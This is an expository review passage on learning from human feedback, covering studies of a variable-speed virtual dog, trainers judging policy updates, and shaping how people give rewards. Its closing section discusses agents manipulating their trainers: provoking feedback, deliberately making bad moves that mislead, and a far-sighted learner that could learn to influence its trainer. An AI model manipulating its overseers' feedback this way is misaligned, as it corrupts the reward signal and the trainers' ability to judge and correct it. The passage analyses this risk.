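Time is the whole signal in *A Need for Speed* (Peng, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2016). In this experiment, 60 Mechanical Turk workers used reward and punishment to teach a virtual dog the meaning of commands such as "move the blue chair to the purple room". A version of SABL inferred the task from their feedback. The program then calculated the dog's uncertainty about its next move as an entropy, H, and used it to set the number of seconds per step, T:

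H = −Σ P(a) ln P(a)

T = 0.5 + 1.5 / (1 + e^(−10(H − 0.5)))

P(a) is the program's estimate of the probability that move a is right. A step takes about 0.5 seconds when one move has a probability of 100%, about 0.7 seconds when one move has 90% and another has 10%, and 1.8 seconds when two moves are equally likely. The maximum is 2 seconds.

Peng and colleagues compared the variable-speed dog with one that always took 0.5 seconds per step and one that always took 2 seconds. People taught all three with about the same accuracy. The variable-speed dog learned in fewer steps than the fast dog and in less time than the slow one. It did not take significantly more time than the fast dog or significantly more steps than the slow one.

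People responded to a larger share of the variable-speed dog's moves when it was going slowly, as the researchers had intended. One participant reported feeling less stressed when the dog slowed down. SABL, an algorithm that learns from silence, assumes that trainers stay silent at the same rate throughout, but silence after a half-second step may mean only that the trainer had no time to respond.

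Participants who were told that the dog's behaviour depended on its confidence gave significantly more feedback than those who received no explanation, yet their dogs did not learn noticeably faster or more accurately. Of the participants with a preference, 73% preferred a constant speed to a changing one, because they found the dog easier to predict or control.

### Can trainers tell whether an update helped?

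Trainers can respond sensibly to an agent's progress only if they can recognise it. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) tested this with 280 people and an agent that collected coloured balls while avoiding lava. Participants corrected the agent's actions instead of giving rewards. After each of five rounds of corrections, the agent switched to whichever of several ready-made policies best matched the corrections so far.

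One group was told only that the agent had changed, and the new policy took over automatically. The other three groups watched the old and new policies side by side and chose which to keep. They saw the board they had just given feedback on, a random board, or the board where the two policies' scores differed most.

The researchers counted a choice as correct if the chosen policy did better on average over 18 boards. People who saw the board where the two policies differed most chose correctly most often. Their advantage was greatest when the update had made the agent worse. In those cases they chose correctly 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for people who saw the board they had given feedback on. The second figure is below the 50% expected by chance, even though all participants had been told beforehand that updates could make the agent worse.

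Seeing the same board again helped people judge whether the agent had improved on it, and they rated this display highest for showing how their feedback had changed the agent. So the display that most convinces trainers their feedback works may not be the best at showing when that feedback has done harm.

The most useful display would be hard to reproduce with human reward alone, because the program used the true scoring function to find the board with the biggest difference. That function assigned, for example, 4 points to a blue ball and −3 to lava. If a designer already had such a function, the agent could learn from it directly. Without one, a program could look for situations in which the two policies act differently, but some of those differences might not matter to the trainer.

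### Fitting people to the algorithm

A designer can ask people to give the feedback the algorithm is designed for, instead of adapting the algorithm to people's habits. Simple instructions have had mixed results. Sophie's players gave guidance even though the instructions said they could only give feedback. People who were told that Pac-Man would treat silence as approval gave less useful labels than people who were told nothing about silence.

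Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Booth (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, go beyond instructions. They study three ways to change how people who compare stretches of behaviour express what they want, without changing what they want. These are showing people the quantities that the algorithm assumes they are comparing, training them to follow a particular model of preference, and changing the wording of the question. Showing the quantities has the same drawback as displaying the most different board, because the program has to calculate them from a reward function that it would normally still be trying to learn.

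*Training People to Reward Robots* (2025) applies the idea to numerical rewards for a robot's movements. Its experiment randomly assigns 20 people to practise with or without guidance, and tests everyone without guidance before and after the practice. The practice covers one skill, but the tests cover two. This is a good design because improvement on the second skill would suggest that people had learned how to give rewards in general, not just the right numbers for one movement. With ten people per group, though, the experiment could detect only a large effect.

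Adapting the algorithm to people requires no extra effort from them and can correct for habits they are unaware of, such as a gradual change in standards. But the algorithm can fail badly if it is built for the wrong habit, as SABL did when it treated a reward-focused trainer as a punishment-focused one. Training people can prevent problems that no algorithm could repair, such as anticipatory rewards that do not identify an action, but it takes time, and people may slip back into old habits. It therefore makes most sense to teach people simple things they can control, such as waiting until a move is over, and to use the algorithm to correct for delays and drifting standards.

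### Does provoking feedback corrupt it?

A trainer's reward is useful because it reflects a judgement of the agent's behaviour. If the agent acts or displays something to draw feedback, the reward may instead reflect annoyance or a wish to shorten a displayed bar, but the algorithm will still treat it as a judgement. The burden on the trainer matters too. Knox and colleagues warn that an agent able to manipulate its trainer should not always do so, and suggest that it might ask for help only when it lacks confidence.

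The learner influences all feedback, as MacGlashan and colleagues showed with policy-dependent feedback, but that does not justify adding influences that the algorithm does not account for. COACH accounts for policy-dependent feedback, but the TAMER agents in the Tetris experiments had no model of a trainer who was frustrated or trying to lower a bar.

A learner's behaviour can inform or mislead its trainer. When Sophie looks at three objects or the dog slows down, the trainer learns something true about the agent. If the agent deliberately makes a bad move, the trainer gets a false impression of what it has learned and may waste effort correcting a mistake the agent would not otherwise have made.

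But accuracy is not enough, because the uncertainty chart was accurate too. It also matters whether the trainer can change the display without improving the agent. Trainers could lower the uncertainty bar with any key press, but the performance bar rose only when the agent cleared lines. The dog's speed is probably closer to the performance bar, because contradictory feedback would leave several tasks plausible and keep the dog slow.

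In all these experiments, people wrote the rules the agent used to seek feedback. An agent that learned such rules itself would be more worrying. A myopic learner such as TAMER has no reason to learn them, because it gains nothing from influencing the trainer's later behaviour. A learner with a high discount factor γ could gain from this influence if its model included how the trainer responds.

Tetris also made the problem easy to detect, because its score does not depend on the trainer. If human reward had been the only measure, the 390% increase in feedback would have looked like a success.
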